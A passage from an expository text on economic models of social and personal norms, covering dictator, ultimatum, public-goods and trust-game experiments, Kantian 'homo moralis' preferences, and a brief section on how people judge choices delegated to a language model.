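| Nothing | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| $1 to $4 | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| $5 | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |
| More than $5 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

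The model correctly predicts the direction of each main change but underestimates its size. Krupka and Weber estimated the weights from these same choices, which makes a good fit easier. But the two games share weights, so the predicted differences between them come entirely from the ratings. Several other teams found no difference between giving and taking, so the bully experiment alone is not enough to establish the model.

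The model also explains intermediate gifts less well than it appears to. In the ratings for the standard game, giving a first dollar raises the norm score by 0.16, and each further dollar up to $5 raises it by more than the last. If every dollar is worth the same to the dictator, anyone who cares enough about the norm to give $1 should give $5. The model therefore produces gifts of $1 to $4 only because it allows for choices that don't maximize people's utility. Fehr and Schmidt's original function has much the same problem. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's curved cost avoids it, as would assuming that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.

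Krupka and Weber's raters also judged choices from the earlier experiments that money alone could not explain. When dictators could leave with $10 and avoid the game, leaving scored −0.07, while playing and keeping everything scored −0.82. This explains why someone might share when forced to play but leave when allowed to. In List's experiment, keeping everything scored −0.75 when the dictator could only give and −0.26 when the dictator could also take $1. Ratings of gifts of half or more hardly changed.

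The best test used the weights from the standard and bully games to predict choices in these other experiments. They correctly predicted the main effects of being able to leave or take money. They also predicted that many dictators would choose not to find out how their decision affected the recipient, if given the choice. But they predicted too much fair behaviour in List's game, where there was less money to divide. The estimates for that game suggest that people were willing to give up about half as much money to follow the norm as in the other two experiments. Krupka and Weber expect that much larger sums would also require different weights. The model predicts how behaviour changes with the rules better than it predicts exact amounts. They also tested it only on dictator games, where players don't have to guess what anyone else will do.

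### Waiting at a red light

In their 2015 paper, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured each person's norm sensitivity separately, using a task that involves no sharing. Each subject moves a stick figure past five red traffic lights on a screen. Every light turns green five seconds after the figure arrives, but the subject can walk on at any time. Subjects start with €8 and lose 8 cents a second, so someone who waits at every light earns €4 and someone who never waits earns €6. Subjects read in the instructions that "the rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green", but there is no punishment for breaking it.

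Waiting costs the subject money and helps no other subject. Social preferences and selfishness therefore both predict that nobody will wait. But 62.5% of the 552 subjects in Maastricht who read this rule waited at all five lights. When the experimenters said that the lights would turn green after five seconds but did not call this a rule, 12.5% waited that long. So most of the waiting came from the statement of a rule rather than from habits learned on the street.

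If waiting time measures norm sensitivity, people who wait longer should also follow other norms more closely. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tested this by having each subject play one of four games after the traffic-light task.

The most striking results came from a public-goods game. Without telling the subjects, the experimenters grouped those who had waited longest (the rule-followers) together and those who had waited least (the rule-breakers) together. Both kinds of group began by contributing about 58% of their money. By the tenth round, the rule-followers were contributing 64% and the rule-breakers 29%. In unsorted groups, contributions fell over time and a person's waiting time did not predict how much they contributed.

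Kimbrough and Vostroknutov think the norm is to contribute as long as others do. Under this norm, a rule-follower surrounded by rule-breakers has no reason to keep contributing. Two other findings fit this interpretation. People who had waited longer adjusted their contributions somewhat more to what others had contributed, though the effect was only marginally significant. And when the experimenters used Krupka and Weber's method to measure the norm, raters judged selfish contributions less harshly if the rest of the group had contributed little. The results are also evidence against the idea that waiting simply measures kindness, because kind people should contribute more whichever group they are in.

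The task did less well in the other games:

| Choice | Relation to waiting time |
|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | Weak positive correlation (0.19, p = 0.06) |
| Proposer's offer | No significant correlation (0.11) |
| Responder's minimum acceptable offer | Almost no correlation (0.03) |
| Investor's transfer in the trust game | No significant difference between sorted groups |
| Trustee's repayment | Higher in groups of rule-followers (p = 0.07) |

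Capraro and Perc overstate the evidence when they report that the task predicts giving, trustworthiness and the rejection of low offers. Responders who had waited longest demanded about €5 out of €16, while those who had waited least demanded about €2, but there were only seven people in each group.

We would expect some of the weak results under the model. Proposers' offers and investors' transfers can be strategic, so they need not depend on the person's own norm sensitivity. Raters considered every minimum a responder could set from zero up to half roughly equally appropriate, so a norm-follower would have little reason to choose one over another. Trustees' behavior in the trust game is harder to explain. Raters thought it most appropriate for trustees to return everything they had received, yet almost nobody returned more than half.

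Noise in the measure may be part of the problem, because most subjects waited at every light, so the task could not distinguish between them. In a simpler task, subjects put virtual balls into one of two buckets, and the rule is to use the bucket that pays half as much. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov report a correlation of 0.41 between following this rule and giving in the dictator game. *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2018) reports that people in five countries made similar choices in an abstract task of this kind.

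It's less clear why people follow these rules. They may be doing what they think the experimenter wants. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept this but argue that wanting to meet the experimenter's expectations is itself a form of norm-following. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict behaviour in laboratories. It is less helpful for finding out whether people give because they think giving is right, since an obedient subject might both wait at the lights and give money to please the experimenter. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments with 14,034 people that distinguish respect for rules from incentives, beliefs about what others do or expect, and concern for others.

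### When a lie helps everyone

White lies that benefit both people are a useful test of these models. In the experiment by Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues, telling the truth paid each of two people 10 cents and lying paid each 15. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's dissatisfaction theory, the truth leaves each person 5 cents short of what they could have had, while the lie leaves nobody short. The lie therefore has the higher norm score and also pays the chooser more, so the theory predicts that everybody will lie, however much they care about norms.

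The same argument applies whenever one option pays everyone more than another. The better-paid option always causes less dissatisfaction, because each player misses out on less under it, whatever third option we compare the two with. Capraro and Perc consider this a limitation of the theory, because some people tell the truth even when a lie would help everyone. They also cite trade-off games in which the experimenters described the option that was better for everyone as morally wrong, and people tended to choose the other option.

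Some of the truth-tellers in the white-lie experiment may have been careless, but the theory cannot explain even a few deliberate ones. The standard and bully games pose a related problem. Both offer the same eleven final divisions of money, so a score based only on those divisions must be the same in both games, but raters judged them differently.

One defense of the theory is that it describes fairness in dividing money, and that honesty is a separate norm. That seems plausible, but the theory would then need a term for honesty, and the modeler would have to decide how much weight to give it when honesty conflicts with fairness.

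The other versions allow people to disapprove of an option that pays everyone more. Levitt and List's moral cost can include a rule against lying. Krupka and Weber's raters could give a helpful lie a low score. Capraro and Perc's function and Bašić and Verrina's both allow a person to think the lie wrong by their own standards. These models can accommodate the truth-tellers, but they predict them only if someone first measures how people judge the lie. Capraro and Perc knew of no study that had directly tested the role of personal norms in the sender-receiver game. Their indirect evidence was that people who told the truth also tended to give and cooperate more.

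### Norms for machines that act for people

Krupka and Weber's method can also show whether a norm depends on who or what makes the decision. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used it in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* to study people who delegate a choice to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their two experiments included 2,658 people from representative UK and US samples.

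In the first experiment, participants rated the appropriateness of all eleven ways to divide £10 in a dictator game, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some read that a person had made the decision, others that the person had left it to a language model. The equal split had the highest average rating in both cases. But participants rated eight of the divisions as less appropriate when the model had chosen them. The equal split scored about 0.2 lower.

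In the second experiment, participants rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. Overall, they rated rejections by a language model acting for a person about as appropriate as rejections by the person. They thought it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from a model than one from another person. This difference appeared mainly for offers of more than half the money, although Niszczota and Antoniou had expected it to be largest for low offers.

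In the additive model, lowering every score by the same amount would not change which division is best, because only differences between scores matter. But it would make delegating the decision less attractive than making it oneself. In the first experiment, ratings fell by about 0.2 for an equal split but only 0.1 for keeping everything, which also slightly weakens the case for sharing when a model decides. Niszczota and Antoniou measured only ratings, so whether people would delegate less, or tell a model to share less, remains to be tested.

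## Whose standard people follow, their own or society's

Krupka and Weber's norm score is the same for everyone in a society, while the score that Capraro and Perc use varies from person to person. The difference matters most when someone disagrees with the people around them. Capraro and colleagues give the example of a vegan who can buy a steak for $5 or a vegan meal for $10, and who believes most people would find the steak more appropriate. If her utility depends only on money and other people's approval, she buys the steak however much she cares about approval, because it is both cheaper and more approved of. If her utility instead depends on money and her personal norm, with 1 unit of utility per dollar and moral scores of −1 for the steak and +1 for the vegan meal, she buys the vegan meal when the weight on her personal norm is above 2.5.

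Capraro and Perc's moral preference hypothesis is that people want to follow their personal norms, independently of the money at stake. They use it to explain gifts, cooperation, honesty, trustees' repayments, the rejection of low offers, and choices between an equal division and a larger total. They argue that in one-shot anonymous games, people's own standards explain behaviour better than what others do or approve of. They don't claim that money and social norms are irrelevant, and they accept that a personal norm may begin as a social norm that someone has adopted.

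The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has a different account, in which people follow a social norm only if they believe that most others follow it and think everyone should. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, a guide to measuring norms, contrasts these conditional preferences with moral ones, which don't depend on what others do or think. Experimenters can test the difference by changing what people believe about others. This should affect people who follow personal norms only if it changes their view of what is right, whereas people who follow social norms should behave differently even if it doesn't. Capraro and Perc's hypothesis also implies that reminding people of their own standards can affect what they do in private.

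### Fair offers and fair coins

Responders reject an 8-2 split more often when the proposer could have offered 5-5. *Behaving as Expected* (Bicchieri and Chavez, 2010) tested whether judgements of fairness explain this. Proposers could offer 5-5, offer 8-2, or let a coin toss decide between the two. Responders said which options they considered fair and what they thought other responders would say. Everyone played three times. In one game, the responder would know if the proposer had used the coin. In another, the responder didn't know the coin was an option. In the third, the responder knew it was an option but not whether the proposer had used it.

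*Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game* (Castelli, Massaro and colleagues, 2014) reports that nearly all the adults considered 5-5 fair, about 60% considered the coin fair, and only 14% to 17% considered 8-2 fair. When an 8-2 offer might have come from the coin, 18.2% of responders rejected it. *A structured approach* reports that in one of Bicchieri and Chavez's experiments with this game, 25% of responders rejected 8-2 when the proposer had chosen it, and nobody rejected it when it came from the coin.

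Capraro and Perc conclude that responders follow their personal norms, but responders' judgements of fairness only loosely match their behaviour. In the experiment with the 25% rejection rate, 78% of responders did not consider 8-2 fair, so most of those who thought it unfair would still accept it. About half did not consider the coin fair either, yet accepted its results. This is compatible with people following personal norms, because rejecting the offer costs $2 and some people may not care enough about fairness to pay that. But the responders said only which offers were fair, and someone can think an offer unfair without thinking it right to reject it.

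Bicchieri and Chavez themselves explained their results by what people believe others think they ought to do. The proposers' choices fit this explanation better than one based on personal norms. Proposers used the coin more often than they offered 5-5 when responders would know about it, but chose 8-2 more often than 5-5 when responders couldn't tell. Someone following a purely personal norm would have no reason to exploit the responder's ignorance. Capraro and Perc could reply that proposers have a selfish reason to avoid rejection, so their offers are a poor test of moral motives.

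Children can judge a procedure fair and still reject its result. Castelli and colleagues ran the same experiment with 102 Italian schoolchildren, who played for sweets or stickers. When responders would know about the coin, 96% of them called it fair. But of the 17 who then got an 8-2 offer from the coin, 13 rejected the offer. Some said they wanted as many tokens as the other child.

### Calling one option nice

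Capraro and Perc's best experimental evidence comes from *Do the Right Thing* (Capraro and Rand, 2018). Capraro and Rand changed which option looked morally right without changing the money. In their trade-off game, one option gave all three people 13 cents. The second gave the chooser 15 cents and the other two people 23 and 13 cents. Some participants read that they could "be nice" by giving money to another person, which produced the larger total. Others read that they could "be nice" by restoring equality.

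In the first of their six studies, with 498 participants, 47.2% chose equality when the instructions called it nice, but only 5.6% did when the instructions called the larger total nice. Each participant also played a prisoner's dilemma, and those who chose whichever option the instructions called nice cooperated more. If people cooperated because they liked equality, or because they liked larger totals, cooperators would have tended to choose the same option under either label. Four further studies found the same pattern with dictator games, and the table includes three of them.

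| Behaviour in the other game | Equality called nice: chose equality | Equality called nice: chose larger total | Larger total called nice: chose equality | Larger total called nice: chose larger total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 23% | 15% | 36% |
| Share given in a dictator game | 40% | 19% | 17% | 30% |
| The same, with the labels "fair" and "generous" | 37% | 19% | 14% | 30% |
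| Share left to the recipient when the dictator could take | 40% | 14% | 9% | 27% |

The third column of percentages is the least reliable, because few people chose equality when the instructions favoured the larger total. In the first study only about 14 did, and the difference in cooperation was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The corresponding difference in giving was significant in the three dictator-game studies in the table.

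Capraro and Rand also asked 369 other people which option was morally right. When the instructions called equality nice, 76.8% said equality was right, and when the instructions called the larger total nice, 86.4% said the larger total was right. So the labels changed moral judgements, but because Capraro and Rand asked a separate group, they could not link each person's judgement to that person's choice.

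The labels might have worked by suggesting what most people do. To test this, Capraro and Rand told another 496 participants what five earlier players had chosen.

| What four of the five earlier players chose | Chose equality when equality was nice | Chose equality when the larger total was nice |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 65.9% | 11.7% |
| The larger total | 53.6% | 16.2% |

Changing the label shifted choices by 37 to 54 percentage points. Information about other players shifted them by at most 12 points, and under one of the labels the difference was in the opposite direction from the one expected. People in this game cared more about what seemed right than about what others had done.

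It is less clear that participants were following their own standards rather than society's. Capraro and Rand deliberately used the labels to hint at which choice was appropriate, and they describe what they changed as a perceived injunctive norm. They also write that the moral ideal "is not individual and can be very easily manipulated". That is hard to reconcile with Capraro and Perc's later use of the study as evidence for internal standards. Both could be right if people have stable commitments to equality and to generosity, and the label draws attention to one or the other. This is plausible when both options are defensible, but the experiment can't show whether people were instead trying to do what the experimenter approved of.

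Tappin and Capraro, in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, point out two other faults in the design. First, the option with the larger total also paid the chooser more. When equality was the nice option, choosing it cost 2 cents, so part of the difference in generosity may only reflect a difference between selfish people and everyone else. Second, the experiments did not separate a preference for morality from a preference for taking action. Capraro and Rand's last study, in which generous dictators had to refrain from taking, partly answers this objection. Capraro and Perc report that Tappin and Capraro's refined test and several other experiments again found that moral labels changed choices in the trade-off game.

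### Advice in public and in private

Schram and Charness (2015) came closer to separating personal norms from injunctive ones. They gave dictators advice from third parties about what a dictator ought to do. Capraro and Perc report that the advice made dictators more generous when their choices were public, but not when they were private.

Capraro and Perc infer that private giving must depend mainly on personal norms. The result suggests that people follow others' opinions partly for the sake of their own reputation. But the dictators may already have known what others would approve of, and so learned nothing new from the advice. Even if the result ruled out social norms, that wouldn't be direct evidence for personal ones.

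Information about what others *do* can also change what dictators give. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) truthfully told some dictators that 60% of the dividers in an earlier session had shared about equally, and told others that 60% in a different session had kept nearly as much as they could. Other dictators read similar messages about what earlier dividers had said people *should* do. *A structured approach* reports that the messages changed both expectations and choices. Dictators who expected 50% of others to share fairly, rather than 45%, were about 6% more likely to share fairly themselves. When the two kinds of message conflicted, dictators tended to follow what others had done. Bicchieri's account predicts this, and it challenges the idea that dictators simply consult their own standards. However, they may have used other people's behaviour as evidence of what was fair.

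A more direct approach is to measure both kinds of norm and see which better explains people's choices. Capraro cites two studies from 2021 that did this. Catola and colleagues found that personal norms explained more than social norms in a one-shot anonymous public-goods game played online. Bašić and Verrina found that personal norms also explained more than injunctive norms in anonymous dictator, ultimatum and public-goods games. When choices were public, though, injunctive norms seemed to matter about as much as personal ones.

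These results fit Bašić and Verrina's utility function, which includes both personal and social norms, better than one with personal norms alone. In a 2020 working paper, Human and Capraro reminded people playing a trade-off game of either their personal norm or the injunctive norm, and found that the two reminders had similar effects. When the norms conflicted, some people followed one and some the other, so the vegan may be typical of some people but not of everyone.

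### Asking people what they think is right

If people already want to do what they think is right, reminding them of it should be enough to change their behaviour. Of the 369 people Capraro and Rand asked, 88.8% thought giving half was the right choice in the dictator game, and 80.7% thought cooperating was the right choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Far fewer people than that actually give half or cooperate, so such reminders have room to work.

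Before people played a dictator game, Capraro, Jagfeld and colleagues (2019) asked them what they personally thought was morally right. Capraro and Perc report that the question strongly affected gifts, and that the effect carried over to a prisoner's dilemma played afterwards. The same kind of question increased online donations to real humanitarian organisations by 44%. Asking is inexpensive because nobody has to monitor donors, pay them or collect information about what others think.

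Answering a moral question changes neither the money at stake nor, presumably, what the person thinks is right, so in Capraro and Perc's function it must work by raising the weight on the personal norm, at least for a while. The weight is therefore not a fixed trait, and if it is measured just after someone has answered a moral question, it may be too high for predicting what they ordinarily do. This also raises the question of how long the effect lasts. In a field experiment on energy use, Ito and colleagues (2018) found that moral appeals based on injunctive norms became less effective when repeated, but their effect recovered after a pause.

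The donation result comes from a single study, and in 2021 Capraro and Perc knew of no other that had tested reminders of personal norms outside the laboratory. Capraro and colleagues do cite a field experiment by Bott and colleagues (2019), in which moral reminders reduced tax evasion in Norway.

Reminders have done worse at reducing lies. Dimant, van Kleef and Shalvi (2020) let people lie for money and found that messages about what others do or approve of had no effect on honesty. Capraro and Perc take this as evidence that social norms are weaker than personal ones, but later experiments give little reason to think that reminders of personal norms reduce lying any better. Huynh, Stratmann and Rilke (2024) found that simple moral cues did not affect cheating online. Morvinski and colleagues (2023) found that reminders of personal norms sometimes made people *more* self-serving when they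 could overpay themselves for work they had done.

This may be because people who have worked for money think they deserve it, so a reminder of their own standard encourages them to take more. Reminders could also push people in different directions. *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments* reports that moral awareness drove people's judgements of fairness further apart in a modified dictator game where they had to trade equality against a competing ideal. A reminder increases sharing only among people who think sharing is right. Nearly everyone in a standard dictator game thinks so, but employees deciding on a bonus or taxpayers who think a tax unjust may not.

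### Standards that suit the chooser

Most studies that measure personal norms find that what people say is right correlates with what they do. This could be because people describe whatever they want to do as right. Capraro and Rand raised this objection to earlier work on injunctive norms, but it applies at least as well to personal norms.

Bicchieri and Chavez's coin game shows how convenient such beliefs can be. The coin gives a proposer $6.50 on average, compared with $5 from an equal split, and a proposer who uses it can still claim to be fair. *A structured approach* reports that proposers on average expected 79% of responders to call the coin fair, when only 52% did. The more support proposers expected, the more likely they were to use the coin. They may have used it because they thought others would accept it as fair, or they may have wanted the extra money and convinced themselves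 that others would accept it. In *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, Bicchieri and Chavez use "norm manipulation" to mean choosing the interpretation of a norm that suits oneself best, and their experiment found a self-serving bias in people's beliefs. Proposers also made a mistake that wasn't convenient for them, expecting only 10% of responders to call an 8-2 split fair when 22% did.

Measuring the norm well before the choice would make rationalization less likely. Schwartz (1977), cited by Capraro, found that personal norms were more closely associated with altruistic behaviour in people whose norms were more stable over time. An excuse invented on the spot would not need to be stable, but stability doesn't rule out every other explanation. People who have always been selfish may also have always approved of selfishness.

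People may also report a more respectable standard than the one they hold. *A structured approach* recommends having each respondent toss a coin in secret, answer "yes" on tails and tell the truth on heads. If 20% of people say "no", about 40% must think "no". This protects the respondents, but it doesn't reveal any individual's opinion, so it can't show whether people act on their own standards.

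### One moral motive or several

Some cooperation doesn't seem to depend on moral motives. In the stag-hunt game, two players each choose between a safe option and a joint project, which pays the most if both choose it but little or nothing to someone who chooses it alone. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the other to cooperate earns the most by cooperating too. Capraro, Rodriguez Lara and Ruiz Martos (2020) tested whether moral preferences also motivate cooperation in this game and concluded that the main motive was a preference for efficiency. This limits the hypothesis without refuting it, because Capraro and Perc apply it mainly to choices that can't earn the chooser more money.

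Rejections in the ultimatum game are a more serious problem, because Capraro and Perc do include them. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) combine social preferences and moral concerns in a model where, they prove, people reject positive offers if and only if they are to some degree spiteful. They conclude that social preferences drive rejections, although moral concerns still matter. The proof depends on how they represent morality. In Capraro and Perc's function, someone who isn't spiteful could reject an offer because they think accepting it is wrong. To decide between the two explanations, experimenters would have to ask responders both whether the offer is fair and whether rejecting it is right.

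Some of these behaviours go together, as we might expect if a single wish to do the right thing produced them all. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found that generosity in dictator games, contributions to public goods and both players' choices in trust games were correlated, and called this general tendency a "cooperative phenotype". But people who gave more were not more likely to punish, which agrees with the separate groups of behaviour that Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues found.

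Pushing people to rely on intuition, for example by making them decide quickly, also affects different behaviours differently. In Capraro and Perc's summary of these experiments, intuition increases cooperation and costly punishment, has mixed effects on giving, and reduces honesty when the victim of the lie is abstract.

Capraro and Perc answer that morality probably has several dimensions. One person may feel strongly about helping, another about punishing unfairness and a third about equality. Psychologists have divided morality up in several ways. Haidt and colleagues describe six "foundations" on which people differ. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) report finding seven moral rules across societies, which rank them differently. Kahane, Everett and colleagues divide even utilitarian thinking into a willingness to harm some people for the greater good and an impartial concern for everyone.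 Someone could have a strong impartial concern for everyone and still be reluctant to harm some people for the greater good.

This is a reasonable view of morality, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Capraro and Perc take the correlation of truth-telling with giving and cooperation as a sign of a common moral motive, and they suggest that giving and punishment are uncorrelated because they come from different personal norms. Both results fit the hypothesis unless someone specifies in advance which behaviours share a norm.

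Researchers could avoid this by measuring each of a person's norms separately and predicting a different behaviour from each. People who care most about helping should give more in dictator games, for example, while those who care most about punishing unfairness should reject more low offers, even if they give nothing themselves. Capraro and Perc knew of no study that had connected different personal norms to different behaviours in this way.

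## Choosing as if others did the same

Models that include norms need a score for how right each action is, and researchers usually get it by asking people. They can instead calculate it by considering what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Philosophers call this universalization and associate it with Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow.

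Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, turned this idea into a utility function for two players:

u(x, y) = (1 − k) · π(x, y) + k · π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the payoff a person gets from using strategy x against someone who uses strategy y, and π(x, x) is what they would get if the other player used x too. The weight k, between 0 and 1, is the person's degree of morality. Someone with k = 0 is selfish, while someone with k = 1 chooses the strategy that would give the highest payoff if both players used it, regardless of what the other player actually does.

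Suppose two people play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each of them 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating pays 3p on average and defecting pays 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. If both players made the same choice, cooperating would pay 3 and defecting 1. The two utilities are therefore

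Cooperate: (1 − k) · 3p + 3k

Defect: (1 − k)(1 + 4p) + k

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when k ≥ (1 + p)/(3 + p), which is 0.43 when p is 0.5. The threshold rises with p because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against another defector.

### Neither altruism nor a false belief

Homo moralis, Alger and Weibull's name for a person with this utility function, cares about what they themselves would get if the other player did the same, whereas an altruist cares about what the other player actually gets. In the game above, an altruist who puts a weight w on the other player's payoff cooperates when w is at least (1 + p)/(4 − p).

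| Chance that the other player cooperates | Degree of morality needed to cooperate | Degree of altruism needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Even a mild altruist will cooperate with someone who is certain to defect, because the altruist gives up 1 point and the other player gains 4. Cooperating with someone who is certain to cooperate takes stronger altruism, since it means giving up 2 points for the other player to gain only 3.

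In some games the two motives can't be told apart. In a four-player public-goods game where each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to each player, altruists contribute if their weight on other people's money is above 1/3. Homo moralis imagines each of the other three players doing the same with probability k, so a dollar contributed returns 0.5 + 1.5k dollars, which is more than a dollar when k is also above 1/3.

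Homo moralis also doesn't think that cooperating makes the other player more likely to cooperate. Take someone with k = 0.5 who thinks the other player is as likely to cooperate as to defect. They expect to earn 1.5 on average by cooperating and 3 by defecting, but they cooperate because the utility of cooperating is 2.25 and the utility of defecting is 2. Someone who wrongly believed that the other player had a 50% chance of copying them would also calculate 2.25 and 2, but as expected earnings. The two would make the same choices, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to ask what they expect. After cooperating, the person with the false belief would put the chance that the other player cooperates at 75%, while homo moralis would still say 50%.

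The function departs from standard decision theory in one respect. It can make randomizing between two options better than choosing either one, which expected utility never does. For example, if the other player cooperates two thirds of the time, someone with k = 0.5 gets the most utility by also cooperating with a probability of two thirds. In a 2012 working paper, Alger and Weibull point out that homo moralis therefore violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in general. Such a person still maximizes a utility function, but it is defined over pairs of strategies rather than outcomes. If both players have the same k and can randomize, they never cooperate in equilibrium when k is 1/4 or less, and always cooperate when it is 2/3 or more.

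### How evolution could select a degree of morality

Alger and Weibull derived this function without setting out to model Kant. They were asking which preferences would survive if people whose preferences led to higher payoffs became more common.

In the model, nearly everyone in a large population has the same preferences (the "residents"), and a few "mutants" have different ones. People meet in pairs and play a game without knowing each other's preferences. Residents use strategy x and almost always meet other residents, so they earn π(x, x).

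What the mutants earn depends on whom they meet. Matching is assortative if people meet others with their own preferences more often than chance would predict, for example because they interact with relatives, neighbours or former classmates. Let σ be the chance that a mutant's partner is also a mutant when mutants are very rare. A mutant who uses strategy y then earns, on average,

(1 − σ) · π(y, x) + σ · π(y, y)

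This is the utility function of homo moralis with k = σ. Residents with that degree of morality already use the strategy that would earn a mutant the most, so a mutant who uses a different one earns less, provided that no other strategy is equally good. If the residents use some other strategy, some mutant can earn more than they do and spread.

Under random matching, a rare mutant almost never meets another mutant, so σ is zero. What a mutant would do against a copy of itself then doesn't matter, and evolution selects k = 0. σ is 1/2 between siblings who each inherit their preferences from one randomly chosen parent. Alger and Weibull also give the example of business students who form partnerships after graduating. If a teacher's new ideas about ethics influence 40 students in an average class of 100, and half of all partnerships are between classmates, σ is about 0.2.

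Selfish people do not always die out when matching is assortative. In the prisoner's dilemma above, homo moralis also defects if k is below 1/4, so selfish people do just as well when σ is below 1/4. The theorem assumes that people can't choose their partners or detect each other's preferences, and its payoffs are reproductive success rather than money. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann found in 2020 that if utility depends on material payoffs instead, evolution favours a mixture of self-interest, universalization and either altruism or spite.

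The theorem shows how such preferences could have survived, but not that people have them. It predicts that the same person will be more moral with family than in an anonymous market, because σ differs between relationships.

### Roemer's equilibrium and a fee for staying away

The economist John Roemer also uses universalization, but he keeps preferences the same and changes the definition of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing their own action while the others kept theirs. In Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, no player would gain if everyone changed their actions in the same way, for example by contributing 10% more. Under this definition, even two entirely selfish players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because each prefers the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation to the payoff of 1 from mutual defection.

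Roemer's theory is simpler than Alger and Weibull's because it has no k to estimate, but it is less suited to one-shot experiments, where some people cooperate and others defect. Alger and Weibull's theory can explain this mixture by differences in k. Their Homo moralis can also respond to a partner who will probably defect, while Roemer's players reason as if everyone reasoned the same way.

In Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg's *An Economic Model of Moral Motivation* (2003), each person works out an ideal contribution, the one that would be best for society if everyone made it, and thinks less of themselves the further they fall short. The model implies that charging people who don't contribute can reduce contributions. Suppose neighbours meet once a year to clean up a park, and the organizers start charging those who stay away. If the money pays for gardeners who do the job just as well, it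 no longer matters whether the neighbours come. The ideal contribution can then fall to zero, and people who used to come may pay the fee and stay at home with a clear conscience.

Alger and Weibull write that incentives can't directly crowd out morality in their model, because the degree of morality that evolution selects does not depend on payoffs. But a fee can still remove the moral reason to act, because it changes what would happen if everyone did the same.

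### Taxing moral consumers

Fosgerau and Weibull (2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, work this out for taxes on harmful goods. Consumers decide whether to buy something that damages the environment, everyone shares the damage, and the government returns the tax revenue to the population in equal payments. In a large population, a consumer buys if the good is worth more to them than its price by at least

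k · (environmental damage − tax revenue they know will be returned)

Suppose the good does $10 of damage. Buying it benefits society only if the consumer values it at $10 or more above its production cost. The table shows when a consumer with k = 0.3 buys it.

| Tax | Does the consumer know that the revenue comes back? | Value above production cost needed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $3.00 |
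| $7 | No | $10.00 |
| $7 | Yes | $7.90 |
| $10 | No | $13.00 |
| $10 | Yes | $10.00 |

The best tax is therefore $7 if consumers don't know about the payments and $10 if they do. With a $10 tax, an informed consumer reasons that if others bought the good too, the extra payments would exactly offset the extra damage. So they buy whenever the good is worth its price to them, as a selfish person would. Fosgerau and Weibull distinguish this from crowding out, because the consumer is as moral as before and would hold back again if the government abolished the tax.

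The result distinguishes homo moralis from Andreoni's warm-glow donors, whose satisfaction comes from the act itself and so doesn't depend on what the government does with the revenue. It also matters in practice, because no single tax gets everyone to buy the right amount if only some consumers know about the rebates. Fosgerau and Weibull cite surveys in which many Canadian and Swiss residents did not know they were receiving carbon-tax rebates.

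Something similar can happen under a strict cap on emissions with tradable permits. Informed consumers see that if others copied their purchases, permits would become more expensive but emissions would not rise, so they have no moral reason to buy less. These results are theoretical and assume that consumers think through where the tax money goes and how a permit market would respond, which many people who feel bad about flying probably don't do.

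### Measuring morality in the laboratory

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, tested whether adding k to a model of social preferences helps explain people's choices. They had 136 people in Tilburg play 18 games for money: six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first, six trust games and six small ultimatum games. Each person chose for both roles, knowing they were equally likely to end up in either, and reported what they thought others would do.

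The trust games show how this separates universalization from social preferences. An investor can leave both players with 30 points or trust the other player, who then either shares, so that each gets R, or keeps 90 and leaves the investor with 10. Suppose the investor expects the other player to keep the money. An investor who cares only about the final division of the money will ignore R, because they don't expect anyone to receive it. But an investor who would share in the other role also considers what would happen if both players acted as they would. If they don't mind being behind, they trust the other player if k is at least 1/3 when R is 50, or at least 1/5 when R is 70.

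Homo moralis does not have outcome-based preferences, even when every payoff is an amount of money. Two choices can lead to the same final division and still have different utilities, because they would lead to different divisions if others did the same.

Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated k together with Fehr and Schmidt's α (dislike of being behind) and β (dislike of being ahead). They based their main results on 112 people, leaving out 24 whose estimates were extreme. The average k was 0.13. They also sorted people into two types and estimated the parameters for each type.

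| | Share of people | α | β | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike being behind or ahead | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Dislike only being behind | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

When people were sorted into three types, k was also positive for each type, between 0.09 and 0.15. Including k improved the fit even after a penalty for the extra parameter, and the improvement remained when the model also included reciprocity.

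The gain in prediction was much smaller. Van Leeuwen and Alger predicted each person's choices in one game from their choices in the other 17. Self-interest alone predicted 48.8% correctly, inequity aversion 55.2%, and inequity aversion with morality 55.5%. Adding reciprocity to inequity aversion raised the figure to 59.1%, but adding morality to both lowered it to 58.8%. Morality helped more in some estimates that assumed people were averse to risk. The best-fitting model for each individual included k in only 21 of 112 cases and β in 77.

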